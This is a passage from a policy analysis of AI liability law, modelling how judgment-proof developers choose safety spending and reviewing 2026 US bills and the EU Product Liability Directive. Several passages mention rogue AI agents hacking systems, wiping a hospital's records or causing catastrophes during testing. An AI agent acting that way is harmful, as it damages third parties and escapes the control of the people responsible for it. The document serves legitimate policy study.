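Test results, like the logs that the example firm would refuse to keep, can help victims prove their case. They can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Concern about creating such evidence can also affect how a company releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, logs may show who used it in a cyberattack, but if anyone can download it, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Liability can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release.

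Other industries have this problem too, but regulators require car and chemical companies to test for many dangers. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because the public depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

Weil's near-miss awards could make the problem worse, because an internal test that found a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be strong evidence for a $10 billion award. Weil would base the award on what the developer knew or should have known, so ignorance wouldn't be a complete defence. But if the developer hadn't run a test, the victims would have to show what it would have found.

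Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. These penalties would help, but Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision. This is a change from 2024, when Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because very dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared.

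The two professors also disagree about which liability rule to keep. Weil wants strict liability because courts applying a negligence rule rarely consider whether a company should have released a system at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find a release negligent if the remaining danger is too great, and that a negligence rule gives a developer facing bankruptcy more reason to be careful than strict liability does.

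One of Ramakrishnan's examples can test the bankruptcy argument. A developer with $5 billion could do $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of safety.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk | Owners' total under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
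| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the owners choose the basic measures. Under negligence, they choose the advanced measures if a court would accept those as reasonable care, because they can spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if the court requires the comprehensive measures, they choose the basic ones. Owners would need more than $8 billion at stake to prefer the advanced measures, and more than $30 billion to choose the comprehensive ones. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would encourage both of the better options. It might, if stronger precautions improved the developer's chances before an unpredictable jury, but this developer wouldn't take the comprehensive measures if courts reliably required them.

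Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of a ruinous judgment can tempt a company to gamble, just as large debts can. A $10 billion award for a near miss could create that temptation even without a catastrophe.

### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

The table compares the three approaches for the system with a 10% chance of a payable accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

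| | Near-miss damages | Government fee | Safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Judge and jury, after a small accident | Agency and surveyed experts, before training | Lawmakers or a regulator, before training or release |
| What they need to know | Catastrophe risk, chance of a small accident, and the link between them | Probability and size of each kind of disaster | Which precautions work and whether they are worth the cost |
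| If they think the catastrophe risk is 0.01% | Award of $1 billion instead of $10 billion | Fee of $100 million instead of $1 billion | Rules omit some worthwhile precautions |
| If they think it is 1% | Award of $100 billion | Fee of $10 billion | Rules delay or ban some useful systems |

Near-miss damages are the most sensitive to mistakes because they depend on more estimates. If a jury overestimates the chance of the catastrophe tenfold and underestimates the chance of the small accident tenfold, the award will be a hundred times too high. Victims can then collect only as much of the award as the developer's wealth covers.

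Underestimating the right fee is worse than overestimating it if the developer will train the model either way. Suppose every $13.9 million spent on care halves the risk, as at the example firm, and the fee falls as the developer becomes safer. A fee set at a tenth of the right level makes the catastrophe ten times as likely as it should be and leaves society about $134 million worse off on average. A fee ten times too high leads to excessive precautions, for a net loss of about $28 million.

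The answer can change if the fee decides whether the project goes ahead. With a fixed 0.1% risk, the true cost to society is $1 billion. A $100 million fee would allow a project worth $500 million, for a net loss of $500 million. A $10 billion fee would stop a project worth $5 billion, forgoing $4 billion of net benefit.

Some safety rules are worthwhile even if the risk estimate is this far off. If a $10 million shutdown system halves a 0.1% risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe, it prevents $500 million of expected harm. If the true risk is only 0.01%, it still prevents $50 million. The government can require the system without settling which estimate is right. But a decision to ban the model depends on the estimate, so officials would first need to make the developer test for the danger and report the results.

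## Testing an AI liability law against the cap

Most of the AI liability measures that American politicians put forward in 2026 would make it easier to sue a developer and win. A firm that causes harm would then be more likely to pay, but its owners could still lose only what they have at stake. To find out whether a law or bill does anything about the cap, ask:

1. Who is liable, and what does a victim have to prove?
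2. Does the law limit damages?
3. Does anyone have to hold assets or insurance?
4. If the firm goes bankrupt, do victims collect before lenders, alongside them or after them?
5. Can victims collect from anyone behind the firm, such as a parent company or the executive in charge?
6. Does anyone have to pay a charge or meet a safety rule before harm occurs?

A limit on damages can cancel out the effect of making liability easier to prove. If a law raised the example firm's chance of liability from 50% to 100% but limited damages to $250 million, the owners would expect to lose the same amount in an accident as before, so they would spend the same on care.

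### How far easier lawsuits can go

Suppose that victims of the $10 billion accident would have a 50% chance of winning under present law. The example firm's owners would expect an accident to cost them $250 million, so they would spend about $4.5 million on care. If a new law made liability certain, the owners would spend $18.3 million, and the accident risk would fall from 8% to 4%.

That would be a good law, because it would prevent $400 million of expected harm for an extra $13.9 million of care. But the efficient level of care is $78.2 million, and once liability is certain, no further change to the rules of proof can increase the owners' spending on care.

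| Chance that a court holds the firm liable | Care if owners can lose $500 million | Accident risk | Care if owners can lose $10 billion | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 10% | $50.5 million | 0.8% |
| 50% | $4.5 million | 8% | $64.4 million | 0.4% |
| 75% | $12.6 million | 5.3% | $72.5 million | 0.3% |
| 100% | $18.3 million | 4% | $78.2 million | 0.2% |

Owners who could pay for the whole accident would take more care with a 25% chance of being held liable than the example firm's owners would if they were certain to be held liable. Making lawsuits easier also gives the example firm no new reason to contain an accident.

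A law that only makes lawsuits easier could even lead owners to lower the cap, because it increases what they save by borrowing against the firm and paying the money out to themselves. Borrowing $400 million this way saves them about $19.5 million on average when the chance of liability is 50%, and $28.3 million when it is 100%.

### Where the measures stood in early December 2026

The table covers existing American law, four American proposals and a European directive. None of the four proposals had become law by 5 December 2026. "Not reported" means press coverage doesn't settle the point.

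| Measure | Status | Who is liable, and for what | Limit on damages | Requirements before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US law | In force | Developers or users, usually for negligence | No general limit | Few |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, 7 October | Developers, for harm to third parties | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate | Operators and developers of AI agents, for hacking | Not reported | Not reported |
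| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 December | Developers, for models' unintended actions against third parties | Not reported | Safety standards, government testing, power to block a release |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Template for state legislatures, July | Developers of the most advanced models, for catastrophes, without proof of fault | None | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from 9 December | Makers of defective products, including software, without proof of fault | None | None |

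The model bill and the directive don't require anyone to hold assets or insurance, and they don't move victims ahead of lenders in bankruptcy. Press accounts of the three congressional measures don't mention such provisions either, but an assessor should check the text of each measure.

### The administration's preference for lawsuits

In October 2026 the Trump administration's policy was to rely on existing liability law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought this would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm".

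A developer with Anthropic's $122 billion in cash could obey that order after most accidents, but the example firm could not obey it after the $10 billion accident, whatever the government threatened.

Existing law also leaves the chance of having to pay uncertain. Experts cited in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say American law may not cover rogue agents.

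By December the administration was relying on more than lawsuits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach. Both measures can be effective even when a developer could never pay for a catastrophe.

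### Three proposals in Congress

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. These are the right victims to help, since they can't protect themselves by contract. But if the final bill does nothing else, it can at most move a firm with $500 million at stake to the bottom row of the care table.

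The bill's definition of a developer will also matter, because the example firm runs agents on a model it rents and so might not count as a developer. If it doesn't, its victims would have an easier claim against the company that supplied the model, which probably has more money.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senators who favour this approach argue that it would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

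The cap limits the effect of the civil claims, but the threat of prison could still deter executives if the offence applies to individuals. A criminal fine on the company is another debt, which the company can't pay if it is bankrupt.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that combines liability with a full set of safety rules. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

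For firms that can't pay, these powers matter more than the liability clause. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties for violations. A penalty for breaking a safety rule can apply before any accident, so it can influence a firm that an accident would bankrupt. Its influence depends on its size. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that state laws on advanced AI limit total liability for incidents to between $1 million and $3 million, while another federal draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day.

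If a rule required the example firm to spend $78.2 million on care, the owners would save about $41 million on average by ignoring it. A single $3 million penalty would still leave them about $38 million ahead. A fine of $1 million a day would cancel the saving in 41 days, if an inspector noticed the violation.

### A strict liability bill that exempts the example firm

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants the law to treat developing the most powerful models like blasting or storing explosives. Developers would owe damages for a catastrophe however careful they had been, and could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously.

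The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It covers companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A covered company with less than $1 billion in assets would be judgment-proof against every catastrophe that meets the property-damage threshold.

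The example firm would be exempt because it hasn't trained such a model. If its agents did $10 billion of property damage, the victims could use the new law only against the developer of the agents' model. If that developer had Anthropic's cash, the victims could recover everything, where today they might recover 5%. They could recover more because the new law would make a richer company liable.

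The effect on care is less clear. Victims could still sue the example firm under other laws, but they would have less reason to once the developer had paid. If the owners thought the chance of having to pay had fallen below 40%, they would spend nothing on care. The bill would also cancel any contract that made the firm reimburse the developer, so the developer would have to protect itself by monitoring the firm's agents.

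If several developers built a model in stages, each could owe the victims the full amount. A start-up with $500 million might take a rich company's published model, train it much further, and cause a $10 billion catastrophe. If the court found that both companies' work had contributed, the rich company could have to pay the remaining $9.5 billion, but the start-up's owners would still lose only $500 million.

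The bill also applies to anyone who controls a developer through day-to-day authority over how it builds or releases models. A founder who personally directs training might have to pay from their own wealth. Passive investors, lenders and board members without this authority are exempt, and so is a rich parent company that leaves daily decisions to its subsidiary. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Bestfoods*, and after that ruling the affected factories did less to prevent pollution.

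The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. Surprisingly, given that warning, the bill doesn't require companies to hold any assets or insurance. Its civil penalties are mostly limited to $5 million per violation and come only after the harm.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It also removes an option in the old directive, which let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from one defect at as little as €70 million.

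The directive also makes claims easier to win. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim against the importer or certain other businesses. This helps when the manufacturer is hard to sue, and may give victims a second company's assets to collect from.

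Only individuals can claim under the directive, though, and they cannot claim for property they use only for work. A hospital could not claim if an agent wiped its records, and neither could most of the businesses harmed in an accident like the example firm's.

If the liable company is insolvent, the directive allows countries to compensate victims through a national scheme, preferably without public money. This would help victims, but it would make firms more careful only if the scheme charged careless firms more.

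Harm during a developer's own testing may also fall outside the directive, because the agent isn't yet on the market. Several of OpenAI's 2026 incidents happened at that stage. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says such incidents have intensified the debate about who should be responsible before commercial release. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have dealt with some of these questions, but the European Commission withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, has called for a new approach.

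### Clauses that deal with the ability to pay

Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, a business that deploys an AI system could ask a court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). If the developer can't pay, the deployer would stay in the case.

A court would need to ask whether the developer could pay the judgment. A developer with $500 million and no debts is solvent before the trial, but it could pay only 5% of $10 billion in claims. If solvency before the trial were enough, victims with those claims could lose their case against a rich deployer and be able to collect only from the developer.

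Foreign developers would also have to name someone in the United States who can receive legal papers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Those that refused could not deploy their systems in the country. The requirement would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but it wouldn't make any of the developer's money available to pay damages.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an earlier version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a separate bill from the CLAIM Act, would have required large developers to tell the Commerce Department who ultimately owns them. Officials could then have seen whether a thinly financed company had a rich parent, but the parent still wouldn't have owed anything unless another law made it liable.

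Requiring outside cover would reduce the example firm's risk more than making liability certain. If victims still had only a 50% chance of winning, but a developer or insurer had to cover $2 billion beyond the firm's own assets, observed its precautions, and charged it accordingly, the firm would spend about $36.7 million on care and the risk would be 1.6%. With certain liability and no outside cover, it would spend half as much and the risk would be 4%.

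### Liability as the main safety policy

Supporters of liability argue that developers know better than officials which precautions work. The Institute for Law & AI makes this case in a commentary on SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The institute wants AI labs to focus on making their systems safe rather than on taking whatever steps would keep the state's attorney general from proving a violation.

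Liability can also apply without new legislation from Congress. Ramakrishnan points out that while there is so little regulation, tort law governs the most advanced AI largely by default. A Lawfare article recommends exploring tort law partly because a federal safety regime will probably need new legislation, though it presents liability as one mechanism among others.

Someone also has to bear the loss. A commenter on Hyperdimensional argues that sceptics seem to want an innocent bystander to bear it even when a developer was careless. That position is hard to defend, which is a reason to have liability even where it deters little.

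The case for a liability law is strongest for harms that are large enough to be worth suing over and small enough for the defendant to pay. For Alphabet or Anthropic, that range extends well past $10 billion. If the chance of liability for a $10 billion accident rose from 25% to 100%, a developer that could pay for it would cut the risk of the accident from 0.8% to the efficient 0.2%. A bill like the CLAIM Act could therefore greatly reduce the risk from the largest developers, even though the example firm would still be dangerous.

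Critics answer that nobody yet knows what the law requires. A start-up with $5 million could spend much of it on lawyers before a court decided whether it had been careful enough. Congress could settle some of this uncertainty in advance. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a March discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, that would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Courts would still have to decide what that duty required for an agent that nobody told to do anything wrong.

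Proving what caused the harm can be even harder. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when they can't get the evidence from inside a developer's lab, and its bill wouldn't require them to. But they would still have to show that a particular model caused the catastrophe, which may be impossible after a cyberattack.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, in reply to the usual objection that it would discourage innovation. But strict liability doesn't make a judgment-proof firm pay for all the harm it causes, because the firm can't lose more than its assets.

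The objection is more convincing for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose such a model would bring its users $3 billion in benefits, earn its developer $100 million, and cause $500 million in expected harm. Society would gain from the release, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would keep the model private. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, although it can't monitor the copies or switch them off.

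A developer with little money has less to lose, so the rule would deter it less. The rule might therefore discourage open releases mainly by the companies best able to compensate victims. Requiring a safety test before any open release would avoid this, since the test would apply to rich and poor developers alike.

Many advocates of more liability also want such rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter asking for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without them. The Future of Life Institute, which had published its strict liability bill two months earlier, also signed the letter.
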